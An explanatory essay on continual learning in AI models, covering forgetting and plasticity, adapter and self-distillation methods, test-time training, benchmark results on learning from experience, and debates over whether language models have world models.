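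Most of what a researcher has to learn each week is new but not deep, such as yesterday's results, an internal tool, or a colleague's reason for abandoning an experiment. Notes can convey this knowledge if someone writes it down and the model applies it more reliably than GPT-5.1 applied the rules in CL-bench. A new theory of how networks learn would be harder to convey. Even then, with new models every few months, notes would only have to cover the concepts developed since the last one. People don't develop a subject like linear algebra in three months, but thousands of AI researchers working at machine speed might, and notes may not be enough to teach it to a model.

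## Can models keep learning by changing their weights?

If a model can't learn a new theory from notes, the obvious alternative is to keep training it. Developers already spend months changing a model's weights before release, but changing them after release, on whatever experience comes in, causes problems that ordinary training mostly avoids.

### Why further training can do harm

A model with only two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1. It has already learned task A, where the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Now a developer trains it on task B, where the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Gradient descent changes each weight by

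Δwᵢ = η × (right answer − prediction) × xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. The model predicts 1 for task B, so it is off by 2. With η = 0.5, w₁ rises to 2, while w₂ stays at 1 because its input was 0. The prediction for B improves from 1 to 2, but the prediction for A moves from 2, which was right, to 3. Further training on B takes w₁ to 3 and the prediction for A to 4.

The model could have done both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer to each. Training on B alone can't reach those weights, because nothing in B's data shows that w₂ should change. Mixing in examples of task A, which researchers call replay, would solve the problem. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes replay as effective but wasteful, because the more a model has learned, the more old material it has to be retrained on.

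A network can also have the opposite problem and lose its plasticity, the capacity to learn new things. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), from Sutton's group, shows severe loss of plasticity in networks that learn thousands of image-recognition tasks one after another. One cause is that some units come to give nearly the same output for every input, and gradient descent can then hardly change them. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives evidence that purely linear networks don't lose plasticity, but they can represent only linear relationships, so they are unsuitable for language.

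Someone also has to decide what the model should learn. Developers filter pretraining data, but a day of an agent's work contains failed commands, wrong guesses, customers' private details and perhaps one useful discovery. A model trained to predict all of it would learn the wrong guesses too.

If a model trains on its own judgments of which attempts were good, its errors can compound, because each misjudgment changes the weights of the model that makes the next judgment. Colleagues and failed experiments can correct a researcher who makes this kind of mistake, but a model trained this way needs some outside check.

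### Adding small sets of weights

One way to protect the old weights is to leave them alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product adds a correction:

W′ = W + αBA

Here α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Training on examples produces a small adapter, which the developer can load for one customer and remove for the next.

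Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is loaded, its correction applies to every question, so the model can still do worse on things it used to know. An adapter also has limited capacity, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with LoRA forgot less than models trained the ordinary way, but also learned less.

Training an adapter normally takes many examples, but a user who wants a model to learn a document has only the document. Context distillation generates examples from it. The model answers questions with the document in its context window, and the developer then trains an adapter until the model gives similar answers without the document. This can take minutes for a single passage.

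Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the adapter in one pass. This second network, a hypernetwork, takes the model's activations for a document as input and outputs A and B. Its training minimises

KL(p(answer | question, document) ‖ p′(answer | question))

where p is the model with the document in its context and p′ is the model with the new adapter and no document. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The hypernetwork learned from about 3 million texts, after which it could process new ones without further training.

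For Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, the adapters took less than a second to make. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. On a sample of 100 questions, Doc-to-LoRA reached 87%, while ordinary context distillation took more than ten minutes per passage and reached 65%. On longer documents, the adapters achieved about 86% of the in-context score on one test but only about half on two others, one of which asks questions about research papers.

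Charakorn and colleagues also found a clear case of interference. When they added an adapter made from the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model's score on SQuAD questions asked without their passages fell from 0.20 to 0.10. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training was.

Later work has improved the method without removing its main limits. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports a generator that beats earlier ones but still trails a model with the document in its context. *Internalizer* (2026) comes closest to frontier scale, generating adapters for a very large language model. The model predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens when given an adapter for each, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. But reciting a document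 is much easier than using it, and the gain on real tasks has not yet been measured. *vSFT* (2026) applies generated adapters to agents, so that a supervisor's plain-language comments change an agent's weights while it works.

A researcher reads many documents, so a model doing the same work would need to combine many adapters. Doc-to-LoRA handles long texts by stacking an adapter for each part, which increases the total rank with each one. At rank 8 each, a hundred short documents would need rank 800. *Latent Merger* (2026) presents a learned rule for combining adapters within a fixed rank. This stops the combined adapter from growing, but it has to lose some information as the number of documents increases.

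Distillation has a more basic limit, because it copies what the model can already do with the document in view. If Byrnes is right that a model couldn't understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context, one round of distillation would store the misunderstanding. Several rounds, one per chapter, might do better, since the model would start the second chapter with whatever it learned from the first already in its weights.

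### Training on the model's own corrected attempts

The best evidence that such rounds can build on one another comes from programming. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It starts like ordinary RL but also uses text feedback, such as an error message that shows the line where a program divided by zero.

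The same model then serves as its own teacher. With the feedback in its context, it recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt. In one example, the user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model writes a range that ends at *n* + 1, which in Python includes *n*. The feedback is "Don't include n". Given this feedback, the model assigns a much lower probability to the "+ 1" and about the same probability as before to most other tokens.

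Training then moves the model without feedback towards the probabilities it gave with feedback. For a question x, feedback f and an attempt with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

L = Σₜ KL(p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

while holding the teacher's side fixed. Each possible token gets its own correction, equal to the logarithm of its probability with feedback divided by its probability without. If a token's probability fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the correction would be log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. GRPO, a standard RL method, gives every token in an attempt the same correction, based on the final score. SDPO therefore puts into the weights some of what an error message reveals, which a pass-or-fail reward leaves out.

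Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 131 recent programming problems. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The model was tested on the same problems with new test cases, so these figures measure how well it learned those problems rather than programming in general. On science and tool-use questions, where the test questions were new, SDPO's lead was smaller (70.2% to 66.6%).

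A further experiment compares learning in the weights with learning in context on nine hard problems, each of which the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Each method was allowed 2,750 attempts per problem. SDPO, which updates the weights, found a solution in 53.2% of cases. Independent attempts by an unchanged model found one in 41.5%, and a model that kept past feedback in its context window found one in 35.6%. The context window was full after about a thousand attempts, and the oldest feedback then dropped out.

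With one round of feedback in its context, the original model never solved 78% of the experiment's hard problems. SDPO still solved many of them by repeatedly updating the weights, so the model learned to solve problems that it couldn't solve with just the first feedback in its context. This weakens the idea that distillation only stores what a model can already do. But the problems required new combinations of familiar programming ideas, and there were only nine of them.

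SDPO depends on the model being good at using feedback. It did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but its advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier models. Misleading feedback would make the model learn the wrong thing. Errors can also compound. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A teacher restricted to slow changes reached 50.6%, and one that never changed reached 48.8%.

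Many tasks come with examples of good work instead of error messages. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the idea to these tasks by putting an expert's demonstration in the teacher's context. One model learned three skills in turn this way and kept the earlier ones. *iSDFT* (2026) objects that this version treats the teacher's answer as entirely right, and proposes moving the model only part of the way towards it. A theoretical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between self-distillation and ordinary training on examples when there is only one task to learn, so the advantage of self-distillation should be that the model retains more of what it learned before.

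SDPO's measured advantage in retention is small so far. On tests unrelated to its training, Qwen3-8B averaged 43.5% before training, 42.4% after SDPO and 41.8% after GRPO. The SDPO model's score for creative writing fell much more than its average, by about a fifth. If every update removed 2.5% of the remaining score, as SDPO did here, and nothing restored it, 50 weekly updates would leave only 28% of the original score. Losses might level off well before that, but a small loss after one update doesn't show that a year of updates would be safe.

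### Changing weights while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that trains on its context as it reads. After each batch of *b* tokens it updates some of its weights by the rule

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (1/b) × Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where ℓₜ is the error in predicting token *t* and ∇ℓₜ gives the direction in which the weights would increase that error. This is the same next-token training that pretraining uses. With batches of 1,000 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens causes 128 updates. The model can also look back directly at the last 8,000 tokens, so it doesn't lose track of a sentence between updates.

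Continuing to train an ordinary model in this way helped only slightly in a small test. The researchers therefore trained the starting weights to work well with these updates. In each training example, the model updates its weights as it reads a text, and the researchers then adjust the starting weights to improve the predictions it makes after those updates. To limit forgetting, they let the updates change only the last quarter of the model's blocks, and they included a fixed layer in each of those blocks to protect knowledge from pretraining.

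At 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, the model predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. It was much worse at exact recall. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the standard transformer found it 99% of the time and their model found it 6% of the time. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, much as a student remembers what a lecture taught but not its first word. An automated AI researcher would need to remember both general lessons and exact details, and could keep exact results in files.

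Such a model's weights do change, so Byrnes's argument about fixed weights doesn't apply directly to it. But the model starts each new text from the same initial weights, so it loses what it learned from the last one. Unnamed experts guessed that SSI's first model might update its weights while reading, and this paper shows that doing so doesn't necessarily produce lasting learning.

*Nested Learning*, a 2025 Google paper by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, aims for memory that lasts longer. In a standard transformer, the attention layers respond to every token, while the layers that store knowledge never change after training. The paper's Hope model adds a series of blocks that update at different rates between these extremes. Each block changes after a fixed number of tokens, which might be 500 for one block and 2,000 for another, using the errors accumulated since its last change. If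 a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still have it and can help restore it.

Hope also has a component that helps generate its own training targets, so the model partly learns how to update itself. Trained from scratch with 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer. The transformer was better at recalling details from a short text, scoring 67% on one test to Hope's 42%.

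To test continual learning, the researchers converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had learned. Hope with three extra levels of memory came close to the results the ordinary model achieved when learning only one language.

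Two languages are a short sequence of tasks, and Behrouz and colleagues state that forgetting is "not 'solved' in general". They see it as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to store new information. Stability is also a concern, and *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the idea to images, adds a control on the size of each update.

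### Updating only a few memory slots

Forgetting happens in the two-weight example because both tasks use w₁. Lin and colleagues tried to give new facts weights of their own. They replaced one layer of a model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a small number. When a new fact arrives, training changes only the slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. Each slot's score is

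(slot's share of lookups for the new text) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is how many of them use the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that appears in 999 of the batches gets a factor of about 0.001, while one that appears in 9 gets a factor of 4.6. Slots that help with grammar or other general functions therefore stay as they are.

The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and then tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% when training changed only the selected slots. The model learned the new facts at least as well with this sparse method as with the other two.

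The training data probably explains much of the difference between the 89% fall and the point or two that Qwen3-8B lost. In the case of the 89% fall, every batch consisted of paraphrases of one fact, which is about as narrow as training gets. Learning from a single user's remark would be similarly narrow, so that setup may be a fairer test of learning on the job than a varied set of programming problems.

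Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a system can simply look up a trivia fact. They hope their method will help agents become better programmers, but they didn't test skills, which may not fit into a few hundred slots the way a fact does. Their model also had memory layers from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds the layers to already pretrained models, and again reports little forgetting.

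### Keeping a network able to learn

Continual backpropagation, the algorithm from Sutton's group, deals with the loss of plasticity. It trains the network on a stream of examples by ordinary gradient descent, but also keeps resetting a small number of the least useful units to random values so that they can learn something new. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* reports that this solved the problem in its image-recognition experiments and in a preliminary test with reinforcement learning.

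Oak Lab's founders cite this algorithm when they call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The 2023 results are evidence that a steady supply of fresh units lets a network keep learning, but such a network can still overwrite what it learned earlier. A reset could even erase knowledge that is rarely used but important. The algorithm may well be part of a cure, since a system that learns for years needs plasticity as well as memory. Large language models also differ from these networks, and their developers can avoid the problem by going back to an earlier version of the weights.

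### Retraining the shared model

A company could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping its models fixed during use and training each new release on its agents' records, mixed with older data. In the two-weight example, this means training on A and B together, which works. Staff can check the data, and safety testers have one fixed model to examine.

The volume of new data is probably not the main obstacle to updating a model's weights. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents generated 130 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 36 trillion that Qwen 3 was trained on. Retraining is harder in some industries. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a Bosch operation with 25 product configurations over five years, where machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures there by more than 40%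 compared with the alternatives tested. However, the models in that study were not language models, and an AI company's research logs are small compared with its training data.

Privacy is a more serious problem when the records belong to customers. If a customer withdraws permission, the company can delete a note or an adapter at once, but it is hard to remove a lesson from shared weights. A company that trains only on its own research records might still need a separate internal model, because a model can repeat parts of its training text and the version it sells could reveal unpublished methods.

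Delay matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and stops collecting data a month before each release. A new lesson then takes between one and four months to reach a released model. If AI made research ten times faster while training and testing took as long as before, a four-month delay would cover as much progress as 40 months do now. Unless the company also sped up retraining, its models would usually be behind the research they were doing.

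Checking that a model has learned the right lesson is hard, however often it is updated. A failed experiment may mean that an idea is bad or only that someone made a coding error, and if the model learns the wrong lesson, every copy will inherit it. Retraining at least leaves time to check for such mistakes. If each agent updated itself every hour, testers would face thousands of slightly different models, and a test on Monday might be a poor guide to a model's behaviour on Friday. Adapters raise the same problem, although a company could cap their size and test the most widely used ones.

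### Which of these would be a new paradigm?

A frontier company could try any of these methods without first abandoning its current models, but the methods differ in how much they would change.

| Method | Starts from an existing language model? | Does the learning last? | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | Yes | While the adapter is loaded | 7 billion weights |
| SDPO | Yes | Yes | 8 billion |
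| End-to-end test-time training | No, in the published tests | Until the next text | 3 billion |
| Hope | Yes, after more training | Designed to | 8 billion |
| Sparse memory finetuning | Yes, in the later version | Yes | 1.3 billion in the first paper |
| Continual backpropagation | Not tested | Yes | None |

Adapters, self-distillation, sparse memory and frequent retraining all extend current practice. They use gradient descent on familiar networks, and a developer can add SDPO to an existing RL system by changing how it calculates the corrections. If these methods were enough, continual learning would not require a paradigm shift in the strict sense, however much it changed what models could do.

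End-to-end test-time training comes closer to a new paradigm, because it lets a model learn while in use. But it still needs a separate training phase to prepare the model for that learning, and it later discards what the model learned in use. Its network is also close to a standard transformer.

Google's researchers present Nested Learning as a new paradigm. They want models without separate phases for training and use, and a system that worked that way would qualify. Their Hope model is less radical, because its best continual-learning results started from a pretrained Llama and its blocks still learn by a form of gradient descent. Continual backpropagation is also a small change to a training algorithm on its own, but it would belong to a new paradigm as part of something like OaK, Sutton's planned agent.

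The main reason to be cautious about all of these experiments is that the models are small. A model with 8 billion weights is about 1/600 the size Patel estimates for frontier models. Larger models might forget less, as Lampinen argues, and make better use of feedback, as SDPO's results suggest, so the experiments could understate how well the methods would work at full scale. The experiments are also short. The self-distillation model learned three skills and Hope learned two languages, while a researcher learns many small things every week for years and has to retain most of them.

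## How well do current systems learn from experience when tested?

Most benchmarks can't show whether a system learns from experience, because testers reset the model before each problem. If a model solves 80% of a set of programming problems this way, the score doesn't show whether it could have learned anything from the first problem that would help with the second. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues similarly criticize safety testing for leaving out what a system learns after release.

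Letting the model keep its memory between problems doesn't fix this. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, leads a project to measure continual learning, and the data company Snorkel AI helped build its benchmark. In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), he says that doing the first problem in AIME, a mathematics contest, probably won't make anyone much better at the second. A test of learning needs tasks that share something the model couldn't have known from its training, and feedback that lets the model work out what that is.

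### Gain, retention and transfer

Rising scores over a sequence of tasks don't prove that a system is learning, since the later tasks may be easier. To rule this out, testers can run the system twice, once with everything it has kept from earlier tasks and once with its memory wiped before each task. The gain on task *t* is the difference:

gain on *t* = score with experience − score without experience

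A system that already scores 0.8 out of 1 has less room to improve than one that scores 0.2. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the average gain by the room available:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 both count as 50%.

Retention is how much of an old skill survives later learning. If a system scores 70% on task A just after learning it and 60% after learning task B, it has lost 10 points. Transfer is the effect of learning A on the first attempt at B, compared with a system that never saw A. Transfer can be negative, as when a programmer wrongly assumes that a new codebase follows the conventions of the last one. A system can also retain everything without improving, as when an agent saves every result but never reads the files again.

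If a system shows no gain, the tester also needs to know whether there was anything to learn. AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark by Shu and colleagues, addresses this by controlling how the tasks in a sequence relate to one another. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL's sequences cover coding, deep research and language reasoning, and test whether agents can both remember what they learned in separate tasks and combine it.

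### Forty questions about a strange database

Continual Learning Bench has six sequences of 12 to 120 tasks each: fixing bugs, monitoring radio signals, estimating survival from medical studies, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. It is unrelated to CL-bench, which tests learning from a document.

In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. The agent gets no description of how the database is organised, and the organisation is deliberately awkward. For instance, electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices for office products and musical instruments are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns 1 − (queries used)/15, and a wrong one earns nothing.

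Question 8 is how many verified purchases there are in Electronics. An agent that remembers from earlier questions that the reviews are in the table "g2_reviews", and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent with no memory of the earlier questions might need three queries, which would score 0.80, so the gain on this question would be 0.13.

The best system on this sequence was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. It earned 22.05 points out of 40 with its experience and 8.20 without, a gain of 13.85. Its normalised gain was 13.85 / (40 − 8.20), or 43.6%. It gained an average of 0.35 points per question, much more than the 0.13 in the example, so saving a couple of queries can't explain most of the gain. Without experience it averaged only 0.2 points per question, which suggests that it got many questions wrong or used up most of its queries, and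 that memory helped mainly by preventing this.

After question 20, the builders change the database. They add a column of updated Electronics prices but leave the old column in place, so a query that used to be correct still runs but returns an outdated price. They also rename one table and split the dates in another. An agent should drop what it knew about these parts and keep the rest. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa says that models struggled to do this even though they were explicitly told about the change and got feedback that their answers were wrong.

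### When experience makes things worse

The researchers tested twelve combinations of model and memory method, all with fixed weights. These are eight of them, averaged over the six sequences:

| Model | How it keeps its experience | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Everything in context | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with summaries | 23.9% | $39 |
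| GPT-5.4 | Everything in context | 20.1% | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Everything in context | 19.5% | $50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Everything in context | 16.4% | $8 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Everything in context | 6.2% | $15 |

The simplest method, keeping the whole history in the context window, did best, and the most expensive memory system was among the worst. Asawa suggests that beliefs may become harder for an agent to revise once it has written them into its notes.

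A gain of 25% is better than it sounds, because 100% is out of reach. In the database sequence, 100% would require answering every question correctly without running any queries. There is no human score for comparison yet, though Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard page mentions work on one for some of the sequences.

Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. With a notepad, Sonnet 4.6 raised its sales-forecasting score from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12, the best result of any system. Over 120 hands of poker, however, it won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) with the same notepad, compared with 317 without any memory. The opponent follows a fixed style that a player can learn to exploit, but changes style four times. A likely explanation is that a lesson such as "never bluff", which is right against an opponent who calls every bet,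 reduced its winnings against one who folds too often.

GPT-5.4 had a related weakness. It adapted to each new situation but carried little over from one to the next. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first task after each change, when only older experience can help, separately from the gain on the tasks that followed. With everything in context, GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on those first tasks.

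Agents also overreacted to recent feedback. In the sales sequence, one scored 0.945 and decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 230 a year with no growth. When its next score was 0.936, it decided it had predicted too few and forecast 321 rising to 580. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, points out that the score doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, and that the agent should have settled on a forecast between the two. Sutskever's coding model, which brings back one bug when it fixes another, has much the same problem.

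The opposite failure occurred in the medical sequence, where agents estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of studies. Each study measures only some of the relevant traits, so the agent has to fill in the rest from earlier studies. One agent had already seen those traits, but at study 15 it decided that 28 of the groups belonged to another study and gave them all the same estimate. It scored barely higher than if it had given every group that estimate.

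### Do newer and larger models learn more?

Comparisons of models within the same generation do not support the idea that size alone makes a model a better learner. Sonnet 4.6 had a higher normalised gain than the larger Opus 4.7, although the 95% intervals overlap. Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro by ten points, with no overlap. The researchers ran each system only once without memory, so the intervals leave out one source of error.

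Newer models look more promising. Anthropic tried Claude Fable 5, a stronger model released in June 2026, on the database sequence, and Asawa says it outperformed Opus and Sonnet. BestHub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* summarises a post by Anthropic's Lance Martin about the test. It reports that Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded its failures and guessed at the cause, while Opus 4.7 noted what it was unsure of but seldom checked it, with a "verification coverage" of 7–33%. Fable 5 reached as much as 73% and turned what it had confirmed into general rules for later questions. These figures measure how well the models kept notes, not how much their answers improved, and the official leaderboard still had no Fable model in late November.

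Anthropic also had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, and reports that saved notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Anthropic ran both tests and sells the models.

The best independent evidence comes from Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to know it from training. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the opening part of the game 30 times. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Their scores stayed flat, far below an expert's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher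 level.

The models also hardly experimented. A player builds a deck of cards before each game, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Yet Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to their results, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page compares models that play eight practice games before two scored ones with models that play only the two scored games. In July, practice made no measurable difference or lowered the score. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with practice in one setting, and other frontier models completed 2 to 3 more. GPT-6 Astra now scores above the median human player on average. It found a card that let it bypass much of the game's difficulty, as the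 best human player had, and Epoch AI removed the card from later tests.

Epoch AI says that more capable models have taken better notes and learned more from practice. These models improved with their weights fixed during play, which counts against the sceptical argument's third premise, that scale, RL and engineering won't supply the missing ability. July's headline finding was overturned within three months, but the companies haven't disclosed what they changed. The cause could be larger training runs, RL on tasks that reward good notes, or both.

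It is unclear how far this will go. Giving models 18 games instead of 10 had little effect, but Epoch AI stopped doing this in September, so the newest models may not have been tested on 18. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It thought agents would learn more with a better set-up and suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

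Asawa expects one or two more years of easy improvements from better notes and context, but he thinks updating the weights will eventually go further. He would start training from scratch, with a first stage that teaches a model how to learn. He compares today's approach to producing a "super-intelligent three-year-old" that knows everything but can't learn anything new, almost the reverse of Sutskever's 15-year-old. His benchmark can't yet support this view because nobody has run a weight-updating method on it.

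### How close is this to a research job?

These tests cover very little experience. Ten games of Earthborne Rangers take a person 20 to 40 hours, or about a week of work. Asawa points out that people keep learning over hundreds or thousands of tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has longer sequences than most of Asawa's, with 100 subtasks in each of five fields, but even that is short compared with several months in a research group. Short sequences also favour methods that keep everything in context.

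The builders of these tests make sure that earlier tasks will help with later ones, whereas a researcher has to judge whether a result from a small model in March still applies to a larger one in June. Most of the tests also give feedback within minutes rather than after a three-month training run.

The bug-fixing sequence is the closest to an AI company's daily work. It has 19 real bugs in two Python libraries, and agents score higher when they need fewer steps. With everything kept in context, experience raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 7.1 to 9.8 out of 19, but four of the twelve systems did worse with experience than without it. A person would probably have found their way around the two libraries faster after the first few bugs.

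The medical sequence is closer to research than the board game in one respect. The agent gets no score between studies and has to combine them into one account of the disease, even though each has a biased sample. Experts who reviewed the task thought this was possible, but none of the twelve systems managed it. This is only one task, and Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 have no published results on it. If they did well on it, that would be better evidence that models can learn as researchers do than a few more objectives in a board game.

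## Does AI research need a world model that language models lack?

In the medical task that every system failed, the agent had to combine many studies into a single picture of a disease, which amounts to a small world model. LeCun thinks language models have nothing that should be called a world model.

### What LeCun thinks text leaves out

LeCun defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A system with such a model can plan by trying out actions in it and choosing a sequence that reaches its goal. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions.

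LeCun's argument starts from the difficulty of predicting video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a text model copes with uncertainty because it chooses from a finite list of words and can give each a probability. Nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to all possible video frames, and a system that must predict a single frame does badly whenever several futures are possible. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Suppose it is equally likely to fall left (−1) or right (+1). Predicting +1 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Predicting 0 always gives an error of 1, so training favours 0, which represents a pen that never falls. In video, the same averaging produces blurry frames.

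LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next list from the current one and the action. Training minimises

‖predictor(encoder(xₜ), aₜ) − encoder(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where xₜ is the observation at time *t* and aₜ is the action. The encoder can leave out whatever nobody could predict, such as the exact direction of the fall. It could also cheat by giving the same numbers for every observation, which would make the error zero, so developers have to add something that prevents this.

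The approach has produced working systems. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a version that plans robot actions, needs about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable system that generates pixels needs about 4 minutes. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. LeCun also compares the data a child sees with the text a model reads, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, but people born blind have normal intelligence, which weakens that argument.

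### Do language models have world models anyway?

The first evidence came from board games. Around 2022 and 2023, several groups trained small networks only on lists of moves in games such as Othello. The networks nearly always proposed legal moves without being told the rules, and researchers could read the position of the pieces from the networks' activations. Many people took this as proof that predicting a sequence can teach a network about the world behind it. Later work was less encouraging, and one 2024 analysis concluded that an Othello network relied on a collection of separate rules of thumb.

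Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a harder test. If a network has learned how a world works, it should use that knowledge when it learns a new task in the same world. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further, on a small sample of true forces, to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, though the task would be easy for someone who understood Newton's law.

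The researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions, to find out what law it was using. The program found a different formula for each of the five sets of solar systems, and none was Newton's. For one set, the best fit was a cosine of a cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the right law every time.

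The test is a little unfair because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so a network given only positions has little information about the mass. But the network also got the law's dependence on distance wrong, even though the data does contain distance.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with Othello. They trained a network to draw the whole board, and found that it had learned just enough of the board to predict the next move. The boards it drew contained errors, but the legal moves on them often matched those on the real board.

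These experiments show that a model can predict very well without learning the underlying law. They don't show that a frontier language model lacks Newtonian mechanics, since the law appears many times in its training data and the model can write a program that applies it. The worry for AI research is about subjects whose laws nobody has written down. A model could learn to continue the curves in thousands of training logs, as Kepler described orbits, without learning what would happen under a training recipe it had never seen.

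### Why a capable agent must have one

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, regardless of its training method.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. If it can reach a goal in either of two incompatible ways, its first action reveals which one it treats as more likely to succeed. Enough such choices pin down the probability P that an action leads to a given state, to within

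√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible, as a fraction. Take an agent that does half as well as possible (δ = 0.5) on goals of up to 101 steps. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1, so even this mediocre agent must know its environment fairly well. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. Such an agent might have no idea that a rare disaster was possible.

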